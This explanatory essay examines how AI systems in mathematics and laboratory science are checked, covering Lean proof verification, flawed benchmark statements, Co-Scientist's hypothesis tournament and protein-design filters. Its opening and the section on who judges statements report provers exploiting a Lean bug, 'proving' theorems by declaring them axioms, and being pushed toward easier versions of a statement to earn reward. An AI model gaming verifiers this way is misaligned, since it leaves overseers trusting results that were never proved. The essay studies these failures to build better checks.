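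The software around the kernel is easier to fool. Before Lean 4.20.0, a search command could report success for a proof that had never been through the kernel's ordinary check. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. A cruder method is to declare the theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it by citing the axiom. Ammanamanchi and colleagues expect any prover trained by reinforcement learning to find such loopholes if they raise its reward.

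In November 2026, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions for any proof "checked in Lean". Is the statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

Eight days later, the last three got a severe test when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. Dozens of people compiled it, and a tool called comparator confirmed that it proves the intended statement. Every available kernel accepted it, one of them in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and it uses only Lean's three standard axioms. None of these checks required anyone to understand the argument. Buzzard's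 first question is different because a kernel can't be used to settle it.

### AlphaProof and what came after

Lean users can write a proof as a series of commands called *tactics*, and after each one Lean displays what remains to be proved. Suppose the theorem is that the first n odd numbers add up to n². The induction tactic replaces this goal with two others. The first is that the sum of no numbers is 0², and the second is that if the first k odd numbers add up to k², the first k + 1 add up to (k + 1)². The remaining goals and the assumptions available for each make up a *proof state*. The proof is finished when no goals remain.

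Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches through proof states much as the company's earlier program AlphaZero searched through chess positions. For each state, a neural network suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need. If a state has several goals, the estimate counts only the longest branch. Lean runs the suggested tactics and returns either a new state or an error. The search mostly continues from the states with the best estimates, but it also returns to some it has explored less. Once no goals remain, Lean's kernel checks the whole proof. AlphaProof learned its estimates by attempting millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean.

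That estimate comes from a learned judge, since nobody can state the rule that gives one state a 4 and another a 15. It is less strict than a pre-filter because a state with an unfavorable estimate stays in the tree, and the search can return to it. In practice, the computing budget runs out first, so the search fails if the estimate is badly wrong about the one state that leads to a proof. That failure doesn't show whether the theorem is true.

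AlphaProof's scores are now dated. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after days of computing. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, which solved the geometry problem, it scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. *Nature* published the AlphaProof paper in November 2025. About a month later, Axiom Math's AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam competition for undergraduates while the competition was on, according to the list of milestones kept by Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

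By 2026, the size of the tasks had changed more than the scores. Buzzard had planned five years for a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but AI agents wrote one in 11 days. The Stacks Project is an algebraic geometry reference of about 7,654 pages. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents turned it into some 16 million lines of Lean, partly by finding their own tasks and working on them in parallel.

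Some of these newer systems have no separate estimate. *Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) gives general-purpose language models access to Lean's tools without any training on proofs. One model, the Prover, writes a sketch in ordinary language and turns each step into a Lean statement marked `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning. It then replaces the placeholders with proofs one at a time, compiling as it goes. With AlphaProof, an engineer can look up how the network rated a state that the search neglected, but in Ax-Prover the steering happens inside the model's reasoning, so there may be no rating to look up.

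A second model, the Verifier, compiles the finished file and passes the proof if there are no errors and no `sorry` left. This check is useful because the Prover sometimes stops before it is done. The rule is fixed and readable, but a language model applies it, and it covers only part of Buzzard's list. To be sure of the proof, someone would need to compile the file without the model and also check for added axioms and changes to the theorem.

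### Discarding proof states with hard checks

The system by He and colleagues also searches a tree of proof states, but it discards some states using hard checks. At each state, a small language model trained on seL4 proofs generates 128 possible next steps. Isabelle runs them, and the system applies fixed rules to try to repair those that fail. The new states then go through two tests.

The first test looks for counterexamples. Suppose the goal is to show that n² + n is even, and a step replaces it with two goals, that n² is even and that n is even. The theorem would follow if both were true, but both are false when n = 1. The tool QuickCheck tries random values, while Nitpick searches systematically through small finite cases. The second test looks for duplicates. If each of two states follows directly from the other, the search needs only one of them.

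For one theorem, about when adding two signed numbers overflows the space a computer has for them, the model proposed 8,445 steps. Of these, 44.2% led to duplicate states, and 52.3% of the remaining states had counterexamples, leaving roughly 2,250, or 27% of the proposed steps.

The pre-filter removes 73% of all candidates, but as long as its tools work correctly, it doesn't have to be audited for missed discoveries as a learned filter would. A state with a genuine counterexample contains a false goal, so there is no proof to miss, and when two states are equivalent, a proof from one also serves for the other. The filter's 100% recall follows from this argument rather than from a measurement. However, many hopeless states still get through because QuickCheck and Nitpick can't find every counterexample.

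Overflow also seems to be a favourable example. The system found an average of 1.3 counterexamples per theorem, but 11.1 in the searches that found any, so only about one search in eight found any. He and colleagues report that finding counterexamples saves effort but doesn't directly raise the share of theorems proved.

A learned judge ranks the states that survive. The score of a state reached by n steps is

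$$\frac{1}{n^{\alpha}}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the language model gave to step t. With α = 1, the setting that He and colleagues use, this is an average, so long proofs aren't penalised for being long. Two steps with probability 0.5 each score −0.69. Three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 score −0.61 and rank higher, although the model considers the three together less likely than the two.

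The score measures how typical the steps are according to the model, whereas AlphaProof's estimates whether the goal can be proved. Typical steps can still lead to a false goal, so the learned ranking does a different job from the two hard checks. When the search fails, Sledgehammer, a standard tool that calls several automatic provers, tries to finish the proof from the 16 best states.

With the better of two language models, the system proved 77.6% of the seL4 theorems in the evaluation, compared with 40.3% for Sledgehammer alone. Most failures were exhausted searches, and 96% of the 451 failed runs got more than ten steps deep. A better ranking might have led some of them to a proof, but nobody can tell which from the record of a failed search.

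### From a construction to a theorem

Georgiev and colleagues used three AI systems to find small Kakeya sets and prove their size in Lean. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and theirs were in a three-dimensional space with p positions along each axis, where p is a prime number. AlphaEvolve searched for programs that construct such sets, and a fixed evaluator tested the sets and counted their points. This can establish the size only for the primes tested. Gemini Deep Think then worked out a formula for the size and wrote an informal proof of it, which AlphaProof turned into a Lean proof.

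Each learned part determines what the next one works on. AlphaEvolve's language model proposes the constructions to consider, and nothing would show that it had missed a better family. Deep Think's output determines the formula and the line of argument. AlphaProof's estimates determine which formal steps the search tries first. If Deep Think's argument had contained a gap, AlphaProof would have had to repair it or fail.

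The Lean kernel does not check the links between stages. For example, a Lean theorem about Kakeya sets is evidence for AlphaEvolve's construction only if the Lean definitions describe the same sets that the program builds, and the program is not part of the kernel's input.

### True theorems, wrong questions

Lean's arithmetic conventions are harmless if you know them, but they make it easy to write a statement that doesn't mean what it seems to. Every operation has to return something, so 1/0 is 0, and with natural numbers 2 − 3 is also 0.

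Problem 480 in the list of questions posed by Paul Erdős is about infinite sequences $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ of numbers between 0 and 1. It asks whether infinitely many pairs m, n satisfy

$$|x_{m+n}-x_m| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{5}\,n}.$$

Here n is the distance between two terms, so it must be at least 1. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention that a Lean version required m ≠ 0 where it should have required n ≠ 0. With n = 0, the left side compares a term with itself and is 0. The right side divides by zero, which Lean also evaluates to 0. Every pair with n = 0 therefore satisfies the inequality, and the "theorem" takes a line or two to prove.

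Problem 124 is a more interesting case, because the mistake was harder to see and an AI system found it by solving the problem. Take some whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 7 as bases, and try to write other numbers as sums of their powers, using each power of each base at most once. The bases d must satisfy

$$\sum \frac{1}{d-1} \ge 1,$$

as 3, 4 and 7 do, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Can every sufficiently large number be written this way? In the hard version the power $d^0 = 1$ is not allowed, and the bases must have no common factor. In late 2025 Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, received a version that allowed it.

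This makes the problem easy. List all the powers in order of size, which for 3, 4 and 7 gives 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. Let x be any entry. For each base d, the powers smaller than x add up to

$$1 + d + \dots + d^{m-1} = \frac{d^m-1}{d-1} \ge \frac{x-1}{d-1},$$

where $d^m$ is the first power that is at least x. Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because of the condition on the bases. So every entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it. It follows that there are never any gaps: if the earlier entries can make every number from 0 to S, then adding x, which is at most S + 1, extends the range to S + x. Every whole number is such a sum, not just every large one.

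Without the 1s, the sum for each base is smaller by one, so the total can fall short of x − 1, and the argument fails at its only important step.

Aristotle's proof was correct, and the kernel correctly accepted it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that no one noticed the weaker formulation until the system found its trivial proof. A surprisingly short proof of an old problem is a useful warning that the formal statement may be wrong, but only some wrong statements have such short proofs. If the altered problem had been about as hard as the original, the proof would have looked like a discovery.

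Some errors are older than the Lean version. ProverBench, a set of test problems, includes a formula for the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. It uses u = y − 2x and gives

$$x+u\sqrt3=(2+\sqrt3)^n.$$

The solution x = 1, y = 4 has u = 2, so the left side is 1 + 2√3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The source had swapped x and u, so even a faithful translation would be false.

With harder problems, even experts may disagree about what the question was. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Members of the Lean community checked it with verifiers they had built, and it passed. But mathematicians are discussing whether it answers the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

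### An audit of ten thousand statements

In June 2026 Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test provers. Counting all their versions, the collections contain 10,318 statements, many of them copies or near-copies.

The audit relied first on static checkers, hard checks that examine a statement without trying to solve the problem. One tries to prove from the assumptions that the divisor in each division can't be zero, and reports a finding if it fails. Others run similar checks on subtraction of natural numbers, square roots and logarithms. Another searches for values that make the statement false, and another looks for assumptions that contradict each other.

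Contradictory assumptions are dangerous because any conclusion follows from them. In one problem about repeating patterns, the translator expressed "N is the shortest period" as "no number smaller than N is a period." But 0 is smaller than N and counts as a period, because shifting a pattern by 0 leaves it unchanged. No pattern could meet the condition, so a prover could "solve" the problem without addressing the question.

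The checkers reported 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 have a certificate that a computer can verify, such as a counterexample. The rest are only suspicions, since a division may be safe for a reason the checker couldn't prove.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues used a language model to filter suspected faults. For each one, the model read the surrounding code and decided whether anything there made the operation safe. On ProverBench, this cut the number of suspected faults from 427 to 277 and kept every one that people had confirmed as real.

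That is a pre-filter in front of human readers, and it has the usual weakness that "every confirmed fault" covers only the faults somebody had confirmed. On only 55 hand-labelled findings, the most accurate model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, had a recall of 0.86, so it dismissed about one in seven real hazards. DeepSeek-V3 missed none, but its precision of 0.68 and accuracy of 68.5% are what you would expect from a judge that calls nearly every warning genuine, which would save almost no reading.

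Static checkers can't detect that an assumption or the second half of a problem is missing, so language models were given both the original wording and the Lean version to find such faults. On 92 problems chosen because their faults were known, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but about three quarters of its alarms were false. It was bad at recognising when a Lean formula differs in meaning from the sentence it translates, which is the error a reader would most like to catch.

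Test statements that are impossible to prove lower provers' scores, while statements that are too weak raise them because they are easier to prove than the real problems. After the researchers corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand, one prover solved three of them and another solved two, up from none for both.

### Who should judge a statement

A learned judge of statements has more power than one that steers a search, because its mistakes can get a bad result accepted. The system loses time or misses a proof if AlphaProof's estimate is wrong, but when a judge wrongly approves a statement, the kernel will validly certify a theorem that nobody asked about.

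The problem is at least as bad in software. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real programming tasks. One task involves a plotting program that cut off part of the picture because it computed the wrong frame. The specification requires every point to lie inside the frame and each side of the frame to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a frame a hundred times too large would pass.

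Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 95.1% of the tasks when it had a correct specification and 85.0% without one. When it had to write its own, it did no better than with none. Ma and colleagues report that 56% of its specifications passed their audit, but they also report that 51% failed among the tasks it resolved and 92% among those it didn't, which would mean that fewer than half passed. By either account, roughly half of the model's specifications were wrong. Most of the faulty ones specified only part of the behaviour.

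Ma and colleagues put their own specifications through a series of gates that could also be useful for theorems. One confirms that the original faulty program fails the specification. Another changes the correct program one operator at a time, such as turning a < into a >, and requires nearly all the altered versions to fail. Then language models try to expose flaws in the specification by writing programs labelled correct or faulty, and the verifier tests whether the specification accepts those labelled correct and rejects those labelled faulty.

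At this last gate, the judge must support its objection with evidence. If a model suspects that the frame specification is wrong, an oversized frame that passes is enough, whatever the model's reasons. This requirement filters out false accusations and would have helped with the three false alarms out of four in the Lean audit. It doesn't catch faults that the model overlooks. Ma and colleagues also concede that no test can guarantee that a formal specification matches what someone meant in ordinary language.

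In mathematics, people can still make the final decision because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. In extracts from his blog collected by skybrian, Buzzard checks a 1,076-line AI-written proof in under five minutes by reading the statement and compiling the rest. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with Lean proofs for all ten results. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader has to compare twelve Lean statements with the claims instead of checking 249 pages of argument.

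A one-line formal statement can depend on pages of definitions, any of which may contain a mistake. The Riemann hypothesis was less exposed to this risk because its formal statement was already in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, and Alpöge hadn't written it. That protection is lost when the same model writes both the statement and the proof, and pressure to succeed can push it toward an easier version of the statement.

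It therefore makes sense to fix the statement first and prevent the prover from changing it. Lean FRO's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a public benchmark, does this by having people review new problem statements before comparator tests submitted proofs against them. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) proposes a registry that would work similarly, with experts approving the statements and tools checking the proofs. Learned judges can be useful here if they only flag statements for a second review, because a person still reads every statement once and decides on the flagged ones.

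### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a much larger body of work, only part of which had been checked by a kernel. An unreleased model had written 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's repository, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Buzzard later wrote on his blog that about 45% of the papers had Lean code.

A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the mistake, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*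 (2026) credits outside experts.

Press reports of the withdrawal don't mention whether the three manuscripts had Lean code. The manuscripts are very unlikely to have had complete Lean proofs by the same arguments, because the code would have failed to compile at the sign error. They could have had partial code, such as Lean proofs in the two dependent papers that assumed the first paper's construction. Such a proof compiles, and readers can see what it assumes in its list of axioms or assumptions.

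The reports don't separate the 14 revised manuscripts by whether they had the final check, so the episode doesn't give an error rate for either group. Without the check, a single wrong sign spread to two further papers, and people had to find it by reading. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or repairable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

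Checking the proofs in Lean would not have removed all of the work for readers. One mathematician couldn't follow the manuscript on a favourite problem, and another called some of the writing AI slop. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and considered seven relevant. One had been formally verified.

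## Laboratory science: judges that choose which experiments to run

A Lean kernel gives the same result every time it checks a proof, often within minutes. A laboratory may need days or weeks to test one molecule, must pay for materials and staff, and can get a different reading when it repeats the test. A pre-filter should therefore save the most time and money in laboratories, but it is also hardest to audit there. Because the tests are noisy, its mistakes can affect precision as well as the budget.

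### A tournament of hypotheses

A scientist gives Google's Co-Scientist a research goal, and several copies of the company's language model Gemini, each with its own instructions, propose and rank hypotheses such as "this cancer drug will also work against liver scarring". Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, which *Nature* published in May 2026.

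One copy reads papers on the web and writes hypotheses. Another reviews them quickly without web search, to throw out those that are flawed or already known, then reviews the rest more slowly with search. The quick review is probably poor at spotting known ideas. When the team tested the reviewer on ideas from published papers, it rated their novelty 6.1 out of 10 without search and 2.4 with it.

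A third copy runs a tournament. It takes two hypotheses and picks a winner, after a simulated debate of several turns if they rank high, or in a single step if they don't. The winner gains points and the loser loses them under the Elo system, which chess players use. In the standard version, a hypothesis with rating $R_A$ should beat one with rating $R_B$ with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

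and if it wins, its rating rises by K(1 − P), where K is a constant. Every hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts at 1200. One that has climbed to 1400 should beat a newcomer about 76% of the time, so it gains only 0.24K by winning, while a newcomer that beats it gains 0.76K.

High-ranking hypotheses get more matches. Another copy of Gemini combines, simplifies or extends them into new hypotheses, which also join the tournament. The ratings therefore influence both what Co-Scientist proposes next and the final list the scientist sees.

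Co-Scientist's ratings are based on Gemini's preferences, whereas chess ratings are based on the results of games, so Co-Scientist's ratings are only as good as Gemini's ability to tell good hypotheses from bad ones. Gottweis and colleagues tested the ratings on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This is some evidence for the ratings, but a model can work out or remember the answer to an exam question more easily than it can tell whether an untested drug will work.

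The other evidence is weaker. The average rating across 203 research goals rose as the system ran longer, but this shows only that Gemini preferred the later hypotheses. On research problems that the team constructed, a correct solution got a better review than an incorrect one about 52% of the time, or 60% once the reviewer had a summary of recurring mistakes, compared with 50% by chance. Biomedical experts who compared four systems on 11 research goals liked Co-Scientist's output best, but its average rank was 2.36, close to the 2.5 expected if all four were equally good.

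### What reached the laboratory

Oncologists received the 30 top-ranked proposals for reusing existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They chose five based on how the drugs act on cells, and three of those worked against leukaemia cells in a dish. Some of these drugs already had supporting evidence.

The team then asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier evidence against the disease. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, had an effect. It halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for cells without leukaemia, so there may be a dose that harms those leukaemia cells but spares cells without the disease. But two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, more than the cells without leukaemia did. Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations, which the team tested on two leukaemia lines. The drugs in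 two of the combinations clearly reinforced each other in both lines.

The best-known result is about liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Gary Peltz of Stanford asked Co-Scientist for drugs that might treat it by changing which genes are active. According to *AI Co-Scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery*, experts chose three of the 15 top-ranked proposals. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Peltz added two drugs that were prominent in the fibrosis literature and tested all five on live human liver cells. Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs blocked fibrosis, while the two Peltz picked had no effect. One of the successful drugs, the cancer drug vorinostat, blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead to scarring.

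Five drugs is a very small sample. If the two drugs that worked had been spread among the five at random, there would have been a 3 in 10 chance of both being in Co-Scientist's group of three.

The comparison also does not test the ranking, because Peltz chose his drugs from his own reading, not from the bottom of Co-Scientist's list. Gottweis and colleagues report laboratory results only for top-ranked hypotheses, so three successes out of five is the hit rate of the generator, the tournament and the oncologists together. Many cancer drugs kill cells in a dish, so perhaps three in five of the lowest-ranked proposals would have worked too. In that case the tournament contributed nothing, and the published results would look the same.

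To measure its contribution, the team could have mixed high- and low-ranked drugs in one list, hidden the ranks from the experts, and tested equal numbers of each. If 60% of the high-ranked drugs and 30% of the low-ranked ones worked, about 40 drugs from each group would give a good chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot of drugs to test on liver tissue, but not in the leukaemia tests, which a machine reads.

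Researchers at Imperial College London had discovered that certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria by using the tails of different viruses. Before publishing this, they gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was the one they had confirmed. This is direct evidence that the tournament can rank a good hypothesis first, but it's a single example.

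*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* limits the claim to what the drug experiments support, which is that the system, under expert guidance, generated candidates that then worked in cells. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) adds that the hypotheses were mostly straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". The arrangement still saves time. For the leukaemia study, a clinician spent less than an hour writing the research goal and about three hours on the final selection.

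### Research ideas before and after the work

Unlike the Co-Scientist experiments, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested research ideas whether or not anyone had rated them highly. The ideas were for better ways of prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of them, a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24, and other experts had rated them all. Si and colleagues randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. New reviewers then rated the results without knowing whether a person or a model had come up with the idea.

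The table shows the average ratings out of 10 before and after the work, and how strongly the two were correlated across ideas.

| Rating | AI ideas, before and after | Correlation | Human ideas, before and after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8, 4.7 | −0.02 | 4.9, 4.9 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.7, 3.9 | −0.32 | 4.4, 4.5 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0, 4.1 | 0.17 | 4.8, 4.8 | 0.02 |
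| Overall | 5.4, 3.4 | −0.09 | 4.6, 4.0 | 0.16 |

The AI ideas were ahead on every rating before the work and behind on every rating afterwards. The drop is statistically significant, but with so few projects the final difference could be due to chance. A pre-filter that used the first set of ratings would have favoured the AI ideas and lost much of its benefit.

The correlations are more worrying for anyone who wants to filter ideas, because they are close to zero even within each group. They don't prove that reading a proposal is useless, since with 24 ideas a correlation has to reach about 0.4 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and the later ratings are also opinions, from different reviewers. But if experts could reliably spot good ideas in advance, the correlations should have shown some sign of it.

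These judges were people whose written comments show what went wrong, so opacity was not the problem. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed the method would succeed and rated how exciting that would be. One wrote that the outcome was hard to predict and that everything depended on the experiments. Afterwards, reviewers could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative or needed far too much computing. In six of the AI ideas, the researchers had also replaced a study with human participants, an attractive feature, with automatic grading to save time and money. Leaving out those six didn't change the result.

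Si and colleagues suggest training models on the results of published papers to predict how well an idea will work, as Wen and colleagues had begun to do in 2025. Such a model could filter ideas before anyone spends 100 hours on one. Zheng and colleagues measured 61.5% on an easier task, choosing between two finished programs given a report on the data. Published papers are also a skewed source because failed experiments seldom appear in them. Gottweis and colleagues list the same gap as a limitation of Co-Scientist.

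### Filtering proteins before anyone makes them

Protein designers have tested their judges much more thoroughly. A *binder* is a protein that sticks to a chosen target, for example to block a virus from entering a cell. Software can design millions of candidates, but a laboratory has to make each one to measure whether it binds.

Designers therefore first use a structure predictor such as AlphaFold2 to predict how the binder and its target fit together. For each pair of amino acids, one in each protein, AlphaFold2 also estimates the error in their predicted relative position. A low average of these estimates, often called ipAE, indicates high confidence in the binder's predicted position. A typical filter keeps designs with an average below 10 ångströms, or one billionth of a metre. The cut-off is a simple rule, but the estimates come from a trained neural network, so the filter is a learned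 judge.

In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, Bennett, Coventry and colleagues (2023) compared this AlphaFold2 filter with an older one that estimates physical energies. They generated about two million designs per target on a computer and tested about 20,000 in the laboratory, roughly 15,000 chosen by the physical filter and 5,000 by AlphaFold2. At the two sites where both sets contained binders, AlphaFold2's success rate was 8 and 30 times higher. For two other targets, only AlphaFold2's set contained any, and at a fifth site neither did.

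Only about 2.3% of designs pass the AlphaFold2 filter, so it would presumably have rejected most of the 15,000. Co-Scientist lacks this comparison. The opaque AlphaFold2 filter beat the physical filter, which adds up terms that a chemist can name, such as hydrogen bonds, by a wide margin. The opposite was true in Google's data centres, where the readable rule performed better than a neural network would have.

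Success rates nevertheless stayed below 1%. They have since risen a great deal, and far more tested designs are now available for comparing judges. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Overath and colleagues, covers 3,766 designs for 15 targets and uses *average precision* as its measure. To calculate it, you go down the ranked list, note the share of binders so far each time you reach a binder, and average those shares. If a list of four has binders in first and third place, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A random order gives an average precision roughly equal to the overall share of binders.

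The best single score was ipSAE, which comes from AlphaFold3 and focuses on the parts of the contact surface predicted with the most confidence. Its average precision was 1.4 times that of ipAE. Adding physical descriptions of the contact surface, such as how well the two shapes fit together, improved it further. How well each score worked depended on the target.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports the largest recent test. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, chose where on each target the designs should bind, ran the design software and delivered ranked lists of 30 designs. Two outside laboratories made and tested all the designs. Of 1,320 designs for 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound. In the three main campaigns, the share that bound was 49% for designs ranked first, 44% for the top five, 39% for the top ten and 28%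 for all thirty.

Claude had based its ranking mostly on the confidence of three structure predictors. When Shanehsazzadeh rescored all the designs under uniform settings, those predictors had an average precision of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for Claude's ranking and 0.31 for a random order. Claude had also researched the biology of every target, but there is no sign that this helped it improve on the predictors' scores.

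The scores also did little to predict how tightly a design would bind or whether every design for a target would fail. Of the 90 designs for VEGF-A, a growth factor, 54 bound. None of the 90 designs for MBP, a bacterial protein, did, although their median score was nearly as high.

The judge's recall is unknown here too. For every target, Claude had to consider at least 50 structures from each of seven design methods, and designs that scored too low to make the final thirty were generally not tested in the lab. The fall from 49% to 28% shows that the ranking works among designs that had already scored well, but not how many binders were among the rest.

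### When the generator and the filter share a model

A filter helps only if the generator still makes mistakes that the filter catches, and many protein generators use the same models as the filters. BindCraft, described in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025), uses AlphaFold2's parameters to generate binders. According to A-Alpha Bio's *Overconfident*, many methods now directly optimise the confidence scores that designers also use for filtering.

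If a generator keeps changing a design until AlphaFold2 gives it a high confidence score, nearly every finished design, good or bad, will pass an AlphaFold2 filter. In the cost formula, r and f are then both close to 1, so the filter saves nothing. The search also favours designs that AlphaFold2 wrongly scores highly, as happened with the frozen surrogate and the fluorescent proteins.

Such generators can still work well. BindCraft's success rates range from 10% to 100% depending on the target, far above what Bennett and colleagues got by filtering. BindCraft already uses AlphaFold2 to create its designs, so using the same model again to select among them adds little.

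A judge unrelated to the generator may catch more bad designs. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* describes an antibody against the coronavirus that attached at the right place but in the wrong orientation. The generator, RFdiffusion, was developed from the structure predictor RoseTTAFold, and the filter was a retrained version of that predictor's successor. The filter did little to separate good designs from bad ones, which probably explains why few designs worked. AlphaFold3, which came out later, predicted the antibody's real orientation and would have rejected the design. AlphaFold3 may simply be a better predictor, so the case doesn't prove that the filter failed because it was related to the generator.

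Shanehsazzadeh's data allow a similar comparison. Seven predictors that Claude's ranking had not used reached an average precision of 0.57 on the same designs, slightly better than the 0.52 of the three it had used. You would expect this if selecting designs with those three had made them less informative about the designs selected. But averaging seven predictors may also work better than averaging three, and the difference is small.

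Changing the model doesn't remove every shared blind spot, because nearly all these programs were trained on the same public archive of protein structures. One of Claude's targets, BBF-14, is an artificial protein with no natural relatives, and only 3 of 90 designs bound it. Designs for MBP, a natural and well-studied protein, did even worse, so a gap in the training data may not explain the BBF-14 result.

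*Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* found an excess of alanine, a small and fairly inert building block, in binders from RFdiffusion. The researchers think the alanine loosened the contact surfaces and weakened binding, although the designs had passed other recommended computer tests. *Beyond Structure and Affinity* re-analysed two public design competitions and found signs of success in the sequences, linked to properties such as disorder, that structural scores had missed. Judges that assess such properties could catch mistakes that a second structure predictor would probably repeat.

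The shared model matters most when nobody makes the proteins. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* uses AlphaFold3 to evaluate designs from a generator called Genie 3, and counts a design as successful if it passes three thresholds for confidence and agreement with the intended shape. The paper acknowledges that this test has high false positive rates on designs with known results. Success here is a learned judge's prediction, and *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that such figures are hard to compare because studies evaluate designs differently.

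### Reading the instrument

Real measurements also need interpretation. Both of Shanehsazzadeh's laboratories used an instrument that records a curve as the target protein washes over the design and then washes off. If the two bind, the curve bends upwards, levels off and then falls. A sudden square step usually means only that the liquid changed.

The two laboratories agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs they both measured, compared with about 62% expected by chance. One laboratory classified a design for VEGF-A as a weak binder because of what turned out to be a square step. Shanehsazzadeh combined the two sets of results with a written rule and published all the data, so anyone can recompute each verdict. The test is close to a hard check but not quite one, because the rule depends partly on a reader's grade for the shape of the curve, and 14 conflicting cases needed individual review.

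The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, uses robots to make inorganic powders and machine learning to plan the experiments and interpret the results. Its developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), presented it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. According to Chemistry World, they reported that it produced 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days.

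To find out what it has made, the A-Lab shines X-rays on the powder. Layers of atoms at a distance d from each other reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at angles θ that satisfy

$$2d\sin\theta = n\lambda,$$

where n is a whole number. Each crystal therefore produces its own pattern of peaks, and the software looks for a combination of known or predicted crystals that would explain the pattern. The difficulty is that different combinations can explain it about equally well. As Helix (2026) explains, an unfamiliar pattern may come from a new material or from two known ones mixed together.

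The A-Lab used a trained model to decide from a sample's X-ray pattern whether the sample contained the target compound. The pattern is a measurement, but the decision isn't a hard check by the definition used so far, because no stated rule turned the pattern into the decision. The guarantee for pre-filters doesn't apply either, because no later test in the system catches the error if the software wrongly reports a success.

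Chemists soon objected. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, by Leeman, Liu and colleagues, used the A-Lab to illustrate the pitfalls of such work. Chemistry World reports that they concluded the lab had discovered no new materials. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, defended the results but conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns to a higher standard, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*.

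In January 2026 the journal published a correction by Szymanski and colleagues, who had checked the X-ray patterns by hand. They removed one of the original 41 reported successes because the compound had been mistakenly included in the software's training data. Of the remaining 40, they confirmed 36 and found that X-rays alone couldn't settle the other four. Helix gives a misattribution rate of 12%, which is roughly the removed compound and the four unsettled results divided by 41. That is harsh on the software, since the four unsettled results may be correct.

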